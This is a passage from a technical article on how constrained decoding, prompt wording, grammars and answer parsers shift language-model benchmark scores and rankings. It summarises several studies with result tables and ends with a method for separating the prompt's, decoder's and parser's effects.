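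For seven models, the score divided by the parse rate is within two points of the constrained score. The exception is Qwen3.5-2B. Even under a format constraint, only 88.4 percent of its outputs parsed, probably because some reached the length limit before completing the JSON object.

Gemma2-9B moved from last place to fifth. Almost none of its unconstrained outputs parsed, although the model could clearly solve the problems. Much stronger models can also fail this way if they put a Markdown fence around the JSON, which this grader treats as a failure. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o produced no valid JSON on GSM8K under one prompt because it wrapped every answer in a fence. With a more tolerant parser, 95.7 percent of the answers were right.

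The nine models form 36 pairs. The constraint reversed the order of nine pairs, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.5 between the two rankings, and in all nine the larger model overtook the smaller one. Some of the new leads are tiny, such as Qwen3-8B's 0.3-point lead over Qwen3.5-4B. Still, the constraint brought the ranking closer to the order of size, because three of the four largest models had frequent format failures without it.

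### The same reversal on LastLetter

On LastLetter, the same thing happened to a newer pair of models, again with the JSON-only method.

| Constraint | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 23.1% |
| Format | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| Format and validity | 87.3% | 88.9% |

The format constraint alone raised the larger model's score by 63.6 points and left the smaller model's score unchanged. Requiring exactly four letters added only 2.2 points for the larger model and 3.5 for the smaller one.

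Dividing a model's unconstrained score by its parse rate gives a less reliable estimate of its constrained score when many outputs fail to parse. On LastLetter-Extended, Qwen3.5-9B scored 41.3 percent without a constraint at a parse rate of 60.4 percent, which suggests a constrained score of about 68 percent. With the format constraint, 99.3 percent of outputs parsed, but the model scored only 60.9 percent. The outputs that parsed without the constraint may have come from easier items or better prompts, and the constraint may have changed how the model reasoned. Evaluators can use the division to find the cause of a gap, but they need a constrained run to measure its size.

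### How much the prompt wording mattered

The unconstrained scores are averages over three prompt wordings, and the results vary widely between wordings. Qwen3-8B averages 56.7 percent on GSM8K, with a standard deviation of 22.4 points. Qwen3-1.7B averages 17.6 percent, with a standard deviation of 24.8 points, about what two scores near 0 and one near 53 would produce. Two of the three wordings contain the same sentences in a different order.

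With the constraint, no model's standard deviation across wordings exceeded 1.6 points on this test. An evaluator who tried only one wording could therefore have measured a very different lead for Qwen3-4B without the constraint, but almost the same deficit with it.

### When the smaller model leads only under the constraint

Letting the models reason in ordinary text before writing the JSON removes most format failures, and eight of the nine models then had parse rates above 90 percent on GSM8K without any constraint. Adding the constraint reversed only one of the 36 pairs. Qwen3-8B led Qwen3.5-4B by 1.2 points without it and trailed by 0.4 points with it. The method that uses a second model produced the same single reversal. How much a constraint reorders models therefore depends heavily on whether they can reason before writing the JSON.

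On LastLetter, letting the models reason freely before writing the JSON reversed their order in the other direction. The table gives the average score and standard deviation across prompts, in percent.

| Constraint | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2 ± 4.8 | 55.2 ± 8.0 |
| Format | 55.0 ± 5.4 | 56.4 ± 6.9 |
| Format and validity | 65.2 ± 5.1 | 59.6 ± 7.3 |

The smaller model trailed by about a point without the validity constraint and led by 5.6 points with it. That lead is less than the larger model's standard deviation across prompts, so it is weak evidence that the ranking really changed. On eight names, Qwen3-4B led by about nine points with and without the constraints.

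The four-letter result may arise because Qwen3-1.7B reasoned at least as well as Qwen3-4B but made more errors in writing the final answer that the four-letter constraint can correct, such as "aaday" for "aady". When Qwen3-32B extracted the answers from the models' free reasoning, Qwen3-1.7B led Qwen3-4B by 67.3 to 60.3 percent even without a constraint.

### Which models gain from a constraint

With the JSON-only method, a model's parse rate predicted its gain much better than its size did. On GSM8K, SmolLM3-3B gained 0.4 points and Gemma2-9B gained 86.7. Size mattered more when the models reasoned freely first. The two smallest, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3.5-2B, gained 7.0 and 27.8 points, while the other seven gained 2.0 to 4.0.

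A large rise in the parse rate doesn't guarantee a large gain in accuracy. With the JSON-only method on LastLetter-Extended, the format constraint raised Llama3-8B's parse rate from 0 to 100 percent but its score only from 0 to 1.8 percent. The model scored 15.5 percent without any constraint when it could reason in ordinary text first.

One possible reason is that some models reason less inside a JSON field. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 73 tokens per LastLetter item under the JSON-only constraint and scored 9.8 percent. When it could reason freely first, it averaged 157 tokens and scored 65.2 percent.

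The effect of format constraints also depends on how a model was trained. Schall and de Melo (2025) tested 11 models in *The Hidden Cost of Structure* and found that constrained decoding often helped base models, which have had no instruction tuning. It frequently lowered the scores of instruction-tuned models on tasks that required longer answers, but not on classification.

The proposed explanation is that the constraint forces instruction-tuned models to produce structured text, to which they assign less probability than to natural language. All the models needed suitable prompts and enough worked examples to do well under a constraint. Extra examples helped constrained models more than unconstrained ones, so a comparison of base and instruction-tuned models can depend on how many examples the prompt contains.

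Nguyen and colleagues found no such losses with instruction-tuned models, probably because their prompts asked for the same format the constraint enforced. An evaluator can't predict from the type of model alone whether a constraint will help.

In one test of JSON generation, constrained decoding moved a small model ahead of a much larger one. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON*, Matveev (2026) asked 21 models to write JSON records for four cases, such as an order and an invoice, ten times each at temperature 0. Under constrained decoding, the first-attempt accuracy of Hermes-4-405B, a 405-billion-parameter model, fell from 92.5 to 35.0 percent, while that of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 0 to 75.0 percent.

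Matveev suggests that strict grammars often hurt larger reasoning models by pushing them away from the tokens they would otherwise choose. The other results give this little support. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 55 to 65 percent, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B rose from 82.5 to 87.5 percent. Most of the 21 models moved by 10 points or less. One recurring error can cause a large drop, because each case is worth 25 points and repeated runs at temperature 0 tend to repeat the same mistake.

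Hermes-4-405B also reached 100 percent under the constraint when it could see its errors and try again up to three times, so the mask did not rule out the right answers. Given the result that masking causes no loss, the grader may have accepted outputs that the mask blocked, or the commercial service that ran the models may have changed something else along with the mask.

### Writing a draft before the constrained answer

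If a model reasons worse inside JSON, the evaluator can use draft-conditioned constrained decoding, the method from *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*. The model first writes a draft outside JSON, then the same model or a smaller one converts it to JSON under the mask. An answer counts only if it is correct and in the required format.

The table compares ordinary masking with a draft followed by masking, in percent. Each model wrote its own draft.

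| Model | GSM8K, mask only → with draft | MATH-500, mask only → with draft |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.2 → 39.0 | 6.0 → 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.4 → 73.9 | 15.0 → 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 73.2 → 84.5 | 33.4 → 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.6 → 91.3 | 43.6 → 52.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.9 → 83.0 | 28.6 → 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.4 → 95.2 | 47.6 → 58.6 |

On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B with a draft slightly outscored Qwen2.5-3B without one, and Qwen2.5-3B with a draft outscored both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B without one. A 7-billion-parameter model paired with a 1.5-billion-parameter model (8.5 billion parameters in total) scored 10.7 points per billion parameters, or about 91 percent. The masked 14-billion-parameter model scored 86.4 percent.

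These comparisons give the draft only to the smaller models. When every model gets a draft, Qwen2.5-14B scores 95.2 percent on GSM8K and leads again. In this table, adding a draft to every model changes the order of only one pair of models on each benchmark. Qwen2.5-3B overtakes Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, and Qwen2.5-1.5B overtakes it on MATH-500.

The MATH-500 reversal partly restores the order the models had without a mask. With the same prompt and no constraint, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 41.4 percent and Llama-3.1-8B scored 38.0 percent. Masking lowered the smaller model's score by 26.4 points and the larger model's by 9.4. The grader accepted correct answers in any format in the unconstrained runs, so the no-loss result did not apply to either model.

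Drafts also use extra tokens, and these explain part of the small models' success. When Qwen2.5-1.5B had to fit both the draft and the answer into 600 tokens, it scored 17.4 percent on MATH-500, only 3.4 points higher than with masking and the same budget. Without that limit, it scored 38.2 percent. For Llama-3.2-1B with 900 tokens, a draft still raised the score from 6.4 to 15.8 percent. A fair comparison therefore has to include the token budget.

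The quality of the draft limits the final score, because rewriting a draft as JSON almost never corrects a wrong answer and loses some right ones. For the four models tested on this point, the final answer was correct in 73 to 84 percent of cases when the draft was correct, but in at most 3.3 percent when it was wrong.

### Answers from a fixed list

Multiple-choice tests allow a much tighter constraint, in which the evaluator masks every token except A, B, C and D. Greedy decoding then selects the letter with the highest probability. Alternatively, the evaluator can let the model write freely and then search the response for a letter.

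These two methods can give different answers even when the free response is readable. Suppose a model would start its response with "The" with probability 0.6, B with 0.2, C with 0.15 and each other letter with 0.025. With the mask, the model answers B immediately. Without it, the model starts a sentence, works through the problem and may end with C. Masking the first token tests what the model can answer without written reasoning, which penalises the models that benefit most from reasoning. The evaluator can avoid this by letting the model reason first and masking only the final letter.

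Restricting the answer also turns unreadable responses into guesses. Suppose a small model gives a readable letter on half the items of a four-option test and is right on 60 percent of those, so it scores 30 percent. A larger model always gives a readable letter and scores 40 percent. If the small model guesses blindly on the other half under the restriction, it gains $0.5 \times 0.25 = 12.5$ points and leads 42.5 to 40, although its knowledge hasn't changed. The evaluator can detect this by checking the small model's restricted accuracy on the items where its responses were previously unreadable, since a figure near 25 percent suggests guessing.

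Evaluators can also compare the probabilities of the full answer texts instead of the letters. This tends to favour short answers, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1. A two-token answer with probability 0.5 per token has a total probability of 0.25, while a five-token answer with 0.7 per token has 0.168. The evaluator would choose the short answer by total probability but the long one by average log-probability per token (−0.69 against −0.36). Two teams can get different scores from the same probabilities, so a report should give the scoring rule.

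In *Large Databases Need Small, Open-Weight Language Models* (Glenn, 2026), restricting the output to a list of options helped most when the list was long. In one task, Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google, had to sort customer complaints about cars into 24 categories. The prompt listed the categories, but the model often answered with something else. Restricting the output to the list raised its quality score by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with gains of 0.05 and 0.04 on two tasks with five categories. Guessing among 24 categories would be right only about 4 percent of the time, so it can't account for most of the 0.35 gain.

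With the restriction, Gemma 4 E4B scored 0.50 on the complaints task, matching the average for database systems that used Google's larger commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. At least two of the three Gemini systems that could run this task did not use constrained decoding, so the comparison doesn't show that the models are equally good at sorting complaints.

On a task that required a JSON object, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score varied with the surrounding software, from 0.97 in one system to 0.60 in another and 0.00 in a third. Gemma 4 E4B scored 0.91 with constrained decoding, 0.90 higher than without it.

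### When a smaller model outscores a larger one

Without a constraint, a smaller model can lead by following the format more often. Let $r_S$ and $r_L$ be the small and large models' parse rates, and $a_S$ and $a_L$ their accuracies on the outputs that parse. The smaller model leads when

$$\frac{r_S}{r_L} > \frac{a_L}{a_S}$$

For Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, the left side is 1.54 and the right side is 1.03. A format constraint brings both models' parse rates close to 100 percent, so this kind of lead disappears if the larger model is more accurate and the constraint doesn't impair its reasoning.

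In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) found the same pattern in smaller models. On 14 structured-output tasks without a constraint, Qwen3-0.6B had a content accuracy of 87.1 percent, compared with 77.7 percent for Llama-3.2-3B. With XGrammar constraining the output, Llama-3.2-3B led with 99.1 percent to Qwen3-0.6B's 94.3 percent. Each task is worth about 7 points, so both gaps depend on very few tasks.

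Under the same constraint, a smaller model can lead if the constraint fixes more of its errors or if it was already better at the task. The strongest example in Nguyen and colleagues' data compares Qwen3.5-2B with the older, larger Qwen3-4B when both reason freely before the JSON. On LastLetter with four names, the smaller model scored 50.1 percent to the larger model's 55.2 without a constraint, and 75.5 to 59.6 with one. With eight names, the scores were 18.1 to 22.4 percent without the constraint and 38.4 to 33.4 with it. The smaller model's lead on four names is well outside the spread across prompts, but its lead on eight names is not. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B stayed ahead with and without the constraint.

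A smaller model can also appear to beat a larger one because only the smaller model is constrained. In Chavan's test, Llama-3.2-1B scored 98.6 percent with XGrammar, while Llama-3.2-3B scored 77.7 percent unconstrained and 99.1 percent with XGrammar. The comparison of StarCoder2-3B with GPT-4 has the same weakness.

Finally, a grader that checks only the form of an answer can hide the larger model's advantage. One of Chavan's tasks required a function call to search the web and another to send an email. Qwen3-0.6B wrote only the search call, both with and without constraints, because the schema accepted a single call. Llama-3.2-1B wrote both calls under XGrammar and got full marks, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

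## Telling the decoder's effect from the prompt's and the parser's

Switching on JSON output usually changes the prompt as well as the decoding, and it may also change where the model reasons and how the grader finds the answer. Researchers argued over this problem in 2024, and later experiments separated the effects of these changes.

### The 2024 dispute over JSON mode

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that format restrictions weaken models' reasoning and that stricter restrictions usually do more harm. They compared free text with two ways of getting JSON. One was a prompt that asked for a JSON object with reasoning and answer fields. The other was JSON mode, a setting meant to guarantee valid JSON. The table gives average GSM8K scores in percent.

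| Model | Free text | JSON requested in the prompt | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |

Llama-3-8B moves from last place in free text to first in JSON mode. The columns differ in more than constrained decoding, so other differences may explain some or all of this change in rank.

Free text and JSON mode can differ in whether the reasoning comes before the answer. On LastLetter, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 56.7 percent in free text and 1.8 percent in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues found that every one of its JSON-mode responses put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the model answered before reasoning. JSON mode often helped on classification tasks, which need less reasoning. It raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 41.6 to 84.9 percent on a medical test with 49 possible diagnoses.

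On 20 November 2024, .txt, a company that sells tools for constrained decoding, published a reply by Kurt titled *Say What You Mean*. Kurt objected that the free-text and JSON runs had used very different prompts. The free-text prompt for LastLetter specified the form of the answer, while a JSON-mode prompt for the same task told the model to use "the tool" without naming one, mentioning JSON or listing any fields.

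Kurt then tested Llama-3-8B on the same 150 questions, keeping the prompt fixed within each comparison. With a free-text prompt, the model scored 66 percent without a constraint and 68 percent with one. With a JSON prompt, it scored 73 percent without a constraint and 77 percent with one. The larger gain, four points, is only six questions, so these results are weak evidence that constraints help. They are much better evidence that the decoder does not cause a large loss, since Tam and colleagues had measured 7.6 percent for this model in JSON mode. Kurt's constraint also required a four-letter answer, so some of the gain may come from that requirement and not from the JSON structure.

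Comparing runs with different prompts would have given the opposite result. The constrained run with the free-text prompt scored 68 percent and the unconstrained run with the JSON prompt scored 73 percent, so one would wrongly conclude that the constraint lowered the score by five points.

dylancastillo.co's *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024) reports an independent rerun. It confirmed Kurt's result for Llama-3-8B but not for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. On Shuffled Objects, a task about tracking items as people swap them, GPT-4o-mini scored 95.1 percent in free text and 89.8 percent with an enforced JSON schema. With three worked examples in the prompt, the gap grew to 92.7 against 65.9 percent.

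These runs still don't isolate the decoder's effect, because the free-text and JSON prompts differed. A third method, which requested JSON through function calling without enforcing the schema, scored 79.7 percent without examples and 69.5 percent with them. Enforcing the schema scored 10 points higher than this method in one case and 4 points lower in the other. The comparison is only suggestive, because function calling is a different interface and failed outputs were retried up to three times.

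### How much the parser can change

Tam and colleagues tried to remove the parser's influence by having another language model, Claude 3 Haiku, extract the final answers. They also scored free-text GSM8K answers with a fixed pattern that matched a number directly after "The final answer is". The table shows both scores in percent.

| Model | Extraction by a language model | Fixed pattern |
|---|---|---|
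| Gemma-2-9B | 86.0 | 82.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 85.8 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.7 | 46.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.5 | 43.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 69.3 | 25.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 52.4 | 10.4 |

Llama-3-8B leads Gemini 1.5 Flash by 21.1 points when a fixed pattern extracts the answers and trails it by 13.6 when a language model extracts them, with no change to the prompt or decoding. An evaluator who scored free text with a fixed pattern and JSON with a JSON parser could easily mistake such a parser effect for an effect of the output format.

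Using a language model to extract answers also affects the score. Kurt rescored one file of LastLetter outputs from Llama-3-8B in three ways. A strict pattern gave a score of 35 percent, the language model 57 percent, and a handwritten set of more flexible patterns 61 percent. The strict pattern had missed answers such as "e-S-S-E" and answers in quotation marks.

Parse failures explain some score losses but not others. When the prompt asked for JSON, Llama-3-8B's LastLetter score fell from 70.1 to 28.0 percent, but only 0.15 percent of its outputs failed to parse, so parsing accounts for almost none of that drop. Claude 3 Haiku's GSM8K score fell from 86.5 to 23.4 percent, and 60 percent of its outputs failed to parse, so parseable answers would have prevented much of that loss.

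### The same prompt with and without the grammar

Lee and colleagues designed an experiment in 2026 to separate the prompt from the decoder. They ran each model in three main ways:

- a free-text prompt with no constraint;
- a prompt that requests a format, with no constraint;
- the same format-requesting prompt, with a grammar enforced during decoding.

The difference between the first two runs measures the prompt's effect, and the difference between the last two measures the decoder's. The researchers left out a fourth combination, a grammar with a free-text prompt, because it produced incoherent output. They therefore measured the decoder's effect only with a suitable prompt already in place.

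The main analysis tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on three benchmarks in four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX), for 72 combinations. The benchmarks were MATH-500, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond and the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic. All runs used plain sampling at temperature 1, with one output per question.

Lee and colleagues applied McNemar's test to each combination, comparing the number of questions answered correctly only under one condition with the number answered correctly only under the other. They found a significant effect in 39 of the 72 combinations. The prompt alone produced an effect in 36 of these, and the decoder was also involved in 12 of those 36. In the other 3, the effect came from the decoder alone. On average, the format-requesting prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, and the grammar lowered it by another 1.6.

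These counts slightly understate the decoder's importance. With 198 to 500 questions per benchmark, a loss of one or two points is rarely statistically significant, so a combination without a significant decoder effect may still have a small one. The averages also hide large differences. The next table shows accuracy on MATH-500 with JSON, in percent, averaged over three versions of the prompt.

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON requested and enforced |
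|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3.1-32B | 91.4 | 86.7 | 87.5 |
| OLMo3-7B | 90.5 | 84.2 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.4 | 77.6 | 71.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | 74.9 | 68.4 |
| Nemotron3-Nano | 71.7 | 70.7 | 70.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 67.4 | 55.5 | 44.6 |

Here the prompt lowers scores by 6.6 points on average, and the grammar lowers them by another 4.3. The grammar's effect ranges from a gain of 0.8 points to a loss of 10.9, which is enough variation to reorder models. Qwen3-8B leads Nemotron3-Nano by 12.3 points in free text and by 4.2 when the prompt asks for JSON, but trails it by 2.4 when the decoder also enforces the grammar. The prompt accounts for 8.1 points of this 14.7-point swing and the decoder for 6.6, so neither alone would have reversed the order.

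The format request seems to lower accuracy by changing how much the models write. Structured responses were shorter than free-text ones in 71 percent of cases, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Correct answers became wrong most often when the length changed most, whether the response got longer or shorter. This pattern was almost the same with and without the grammar. About a quarter of correct free-text answers became wrong in the structured runs, but some of these changes are due to chance, because two free-text samples at temperature 1 would also disagree on some questions.

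### Closed models and an unusual failure

Three of the four commercial models in the same study scored higher on average when the prompt requested a format. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points, and Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano each gained 2.5. The older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points. The gains came mostly from ZebraLogic, where a structured template may help a model keep track of the puzzle's conditions.

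GPT-5.4-nano also provides the study's clearest example of a decoder effect. On MATH-500, it scored almost the same as GPT-5-nano in free text (88.9 against 88.2 percent) and when the prompt only requested XML (86.2 against 86.3). When the service enforced the XML grammar, GPT-5.4-nano scored 29.5 percent and GPT-5-nano about 87. GPT-5.4-nano's responses shrank to 50 to 90 tokens, and some contained a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of an answer. Enforced JSON caused no such loss. Lee and colleagues think the model's training for structured output covered JSON but not other grammars.

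The no-loss result for masking doesn't rule out a fall of this size, because its premises don't hold here. The grader accepted correct answers in any format, including formats the grammar blocked. The XML grammar also banned the characters < and > inside the reasoning, so a model couldn't write an ordinary inequality there. An evaluator who sees a large loss should check what the grammar excludes before concluding that the model can't reason in that format.

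### Formatting after the reasoning

If the format request disrupts reasoning, moving the formatting to a later step should help. Lee and colleagues tested this in two ways with the open models. First, they had a model answer in free text and then reformat its answer in a second call. Compared with direct formatting, this significantly improved 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened 2. Second, they had the model write hidden reasoning before its structured response, which improved 43 and worsened 11.

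For Qwen3-32B, the two-call method turned average losses of 6 to 7 points into gains of 1 to 2 points over free text. Some other models gained far more than they had lost. On GPQA, OLMo3.1-32B went from 2 points below its free-text score to 8 points above it. Reformatting alone can't improve an answer, so the second call must also have corrected or completed some answers, and the improvement therefore overstates how much the formatting itself had lowered scores.

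The same study also tested writing quality, using a language model to judge texts that other models had written in LaTeX, a markup language for documents. As a control, the judge scored the texts again with the markup removed. Qwen3-32B's LaTeX texts scored 6.8 points below its free text when the markup was kept and 7.8 points below when it was removed, so the judge's dislike of markup can't explain the loss.

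### A prompt change that reverses a ranking

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) shows how much a prompt can change model rankings when no grammar is enforced. Fan tested models on 100 problems from the hardest level of the MATH benchmark with two prompts, one for step-by-step reasoning in free text and one for a detailed JSON object with fields for the known values, the approach, each step and its verification. Scores are percentages averaged over three runs.

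| Model | Free text | JSON requested |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 34.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | 44.0 |

GPT-4o-mini leads GPT-4o by 6.1 points in free text and trails it by 9.7 in JSON. The free-text lead is about six problems out of 100. The repeated runs used the same problems, so they show that the lead is repeatable but not that it would hold on new ones.

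The order also depends on the schema, the description of the fields that the JSON must contain. Fan compared four schemas in a separate set of runs:

| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| JSON, answer only | 53.7% | 17.0% |
| JSON, one reasoning field | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| JSON, structured steps | 47.1% | 54.3% |
| JSON, full schema | 36.3% | 42.3% |

GPT-4o-mini scores much higher than the other model when the JSON holds only the answer, about the same when it has one reasoning field, and lower with the two heavier schemas. A result reported only as "JSON output" could favour either model, depending on the schema.

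The full schema adds a format and also makes the prompt much longer, so Fan wrote a control prompt that asks for the same kinds of analysis in ordinary prose. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 62.3 to 53.7 percent with the prose prompt, and to 34.3 percent with JSON. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7 to 80.7 percent, and then to 52.5 percent. For both models, the longer instructions explain less of the loss than the change to JSON does. Fan gives no prose-prompt score for GPT-4o, so we can't tell how much of the reversal is due to length and how much to format.

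A second check showed that the token limit, a setting outside the prompt, caused most of Haiku's loss. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 49 percent of its JSON responses were cut off. Raising the limit to 8,192 lifted its score from 52.5 to 84.0 percent, which recovered 87 percent of the loss. GPT-4o-mini had a similar-looking loss with a different cause. None of its responses were cut off at either limit, and its score barely moved, from 34 to 36 percent.

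The length limit also helps explain why this study's results differ from those of Lee and colleagues, who found no loss for Haiku on MATH-500. They allowed 8,192 tokens and used a simpler schema with one reasoning field and one answer field. Their problems were also easier on average.

Fan compared several modes that OpenAI's service offers, but did not test grammar-constrained decoding. GPT-4o-mini scored 60 percent in free text, 51 percent in JSON mode with no schema, and 34 percent when the prompt asked for the full schema without JSON mode. It therefore did better with some enforcement and no schema than with a full schema in the prompt and no enforcement. When forced to reply through a function call, it scored 10 percent, because it filled in the call without writing any reasoning first.

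One replication failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first scored 93 percent with the full schema but scored 60 and 63 percent in two later runs, while its scores in the other conditions stayed the same. Fan suspects that the commercial service changed. If so, an evaluator who ran the free-text condition in one month and the JSON condition in another could have mistaken that change for an effect of the format.

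### Short answers by request and by force

Response length can also change how models rank. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) asked models to answer briefly, for example in under 50 words on mathematics problems. These constraints were prompt interventions, since the software didn't cut any response short. On selected GSM8K problems, small models led large ones by 13.1 points with the ordinary prompt but trailed by 7.7 when asked for brief answers. On selected science questions from MMLU, their 27.3-point lead became a 15.9-point deficit.

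Hakim had selected the problems because small models did better than large ones on them with the ordinary prompt. Large models would probably improve on some of these under any new prompt, just as people chosen for one bad exam tend to do better on the next. The reversals also come from only 13 mathematics and 11 science problems, so a single mathematics problem changes a model's score by 7.7 percentage points.

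The grader may also have contributed to the large models' gains. For multiple-choice questions, the ordinary prompt ended with "Answer:" and didn't specify a format. The brief prompt asked for "just the letter" and one sentence of explanation, which is easier to parse. The grader marked a response wrong if it couldn't find an answer, so large models could have gained from clearer answers as well as from more concise reasoning. Scoring the original responses leniently would have tested this.

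Ariel and colleagues studied a similar question by changing the decoding. They measured how much models gain from written reasoning over answering directly. Both of their direct-answer conditions used the same prompt, which asked for the final answer without any working. In the requested condition, the model generated its reply freely. In the forced condition, the software inserted the opening of the answer box into the model's reply and stopped generation after at most 16 more tokens. Forcing the first tokens and cutting the reply short are both decoding choices, so the two conditions differ in decoding but not in prompt.

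Switching the baseline between requested and forced answers changed which of two models gained more from reasoning in 18 to 21 percent of pairs on the three main benchmarks. The more accurate model in a pair can have the smaller gain. The most accurate model tested, Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off, gained 2.7 points on MATH-500 measured against its requested answers and 16.0 measured against its forced ones. When asked for the answer alone, it had still given long answers to 79 percent of the questions.

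The decoding choice also determined how much the prompt mattered. Rewording the request changed the order of 13 percent of model pairs on GSM8K in the requested condition but only 1 percent in the forced one. The forced condition prevented written working, so the wording used to discourage it made little difference. A decoder effect measured with one prompt may therefore not carry over to another.

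### Why studies disagree about the decoder's effect

Lee and colleagues found that enforcing a grammar lowered accuracy slightly on average, while Nguyen and colleagues, whose tables appear in the previous section, found large gains. Much of the disagreement comes from how they scored answers. Nguyen and colleagues used strict scoring, which counts a correct answer only if it is in the required format. Lee and colleagues used lenient scoring, which also accepts a correct answer in the wrong format.

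Let $L$ be a model's lenient score and $S$ its strict score, with the subscript 0 for no constraint and 1 for a constraint, under the same prompt. The difference $L - S$ is the share of answers that are correct but in the wrong format. The constraint's effect on the strict score is then

$$S_1 - S_0 = (L_1 - L_0) + \big[(L_0 - S_0) - (L_1 - S_1)\big]$$

The first part is the change in the number of correct answers, whatever their format. The second is the reduction in the number of correct answers that the strict grader rejects. Lenient scoring measures only the first part. A constraint can make the first part slightly negative and the second strongly positive, so a study that scores leniently and one that scores strictly could report effects of opposite sign from the same outputs.

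The data from Lee and colleagues show this for OLMo3-7B. Without a grammar, 64.2 percent of its answers were correct under lenient scoring, but only 39.3 percent of its outputs had the required format, so its strict score was at most 39.3 percent. With the grammar, 61.0 percent of its answers were correct under lenient scoring and 91.2 percent of its outputs had the required format. Its strict score was therefore at least $61.0 - 8.8 = 52.2$ percent, the value if every badly formatted output contained a correct answer. The grammar thus lowered this model's lenient score by 3.2 points but raised its strict score by at least 12.9.

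This fits the result that masking causes no loss. That result holds under strict scoring if the grammar allows every output the grader accepts, but it may not hold under lenient scoring. The decoder itself lowered scores by an average of 1.6 points here. Grammar-aligned decoding, which corrects the mask's distortion, could recover at most part of that loss and would not change the prompt's effect.

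Other differences between studies also affect whether constraining the output raises or lowers scores. Kurt often added a validity constraint, as did Nguyen and colleagues, and this can raise scores further. Tam and colleagues compared JSON mode with free text, so the difference they measured included the effect of the prompt. A constraint can also do less harm to models that reason before it begins than to models that must reason inside a JSON field.

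Strict scoring suits a product whose output another program has to read, because an unreadable answer is useless there. Lenient scoring is better for measuring whether a model can solve the problem, but the grader needs checking because it may be more lenient towards some formats than others. On MATH-500, a rule-based grader missed 3.3 percent of free-text answers that a language-model judge accepted, but 10.5 percent of those in Markdown. Replacing it with the judge reduced the apparent average score loss due to formatting from 10.1 to 6.6 points.

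Human checks can show whether a lenient grader is right to accept outputs that a strict one rejects. Ariel and colleagues had people read 215 such outputs, and the readers judged 98.1 percent of them correct. In the same study, one large Qwen model left out the required answer box in 31,129 of 38,251 direct answers on GSM8K, so a strict score would have been a poor measure of its arithmetic.

### How to attribute a difference

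An evaluator can separate the three effects with three runs per model and two scores per run.

1. Write a prompt that describes the required format in full, with the reasoning before the answer. Write a free-text prompt that gives the same information about the task.
2. Run every model with the free-text prompt, with the format prompt alone, and with the format prompt and the constraint. Use the same selection rule, items and length limit, and alternate the conditions so that a change in a commercial service affects all of them.
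3. Save the complete outputs and score each one both strictly and leniently. For free text, strict scoring means the form that the free-text prompt asked for.
4. Compare the lenient scores of the first two runs to find the prompt's effect. Compare the last two runs to find the decoder's effect, once with each kind of scoring. Compare the strict and lenient scores of the same outputs to find the parser's effect.

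The table applies this to two invented models.

| Run and scoring | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-text prompt, lenient | 80% | 74% | +6 points |
| Format prompt, lenient | 74% | 72% | +2 points |
| Format prompt, strict | 50% | 70% | −20 points |
| Format prompt and constraint, lenient | 73% | 72% | +1 point |
| Format prompt and constraint, strict | 72% | 71% | +1 point |

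Under strict scoring, the constraint turns A's 20-point deficit into a 1-point lead, so the evaluator can truthfully report that constrained decoding reversed the strict ranking. The lenient scores show that the constraint did this by making A's correct answers readable to the strict parser, with almost no effect on how many problems either model solved. The prompt reduced A's lead in problems solved from 6 points to 2. If the evaluator had compared only the free-text and constrained runs, they would have seen this lead fall from 6 points to 1 and could have attributed the whole drop to the constraint, even though the prompt caused 4 of the 5 points.

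Before accepting such an attribution, the evaluator should read a sample of the outputs that changed between right and wrong. Responses cut off at the length limit point to the token budget, and answers written before any reasoning point to the field order. Correct unconstrained outputs that the grammar would reject point to a grammar that is too narrow.

Repeating the comparison with a second wording of the format prompt is also worthwhile. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, enforcing JSON lowered SmolLM3-3B's MATH-500 score by 20.2 points when the prompt gave examples of the format without the grammar, but by only 5.3 when it gave both. The model, benchmark and constraint were the same, so a single prompt would have given a poor estimate of the decoder's effect.

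## Deciding how many samples count and how the answer is picked

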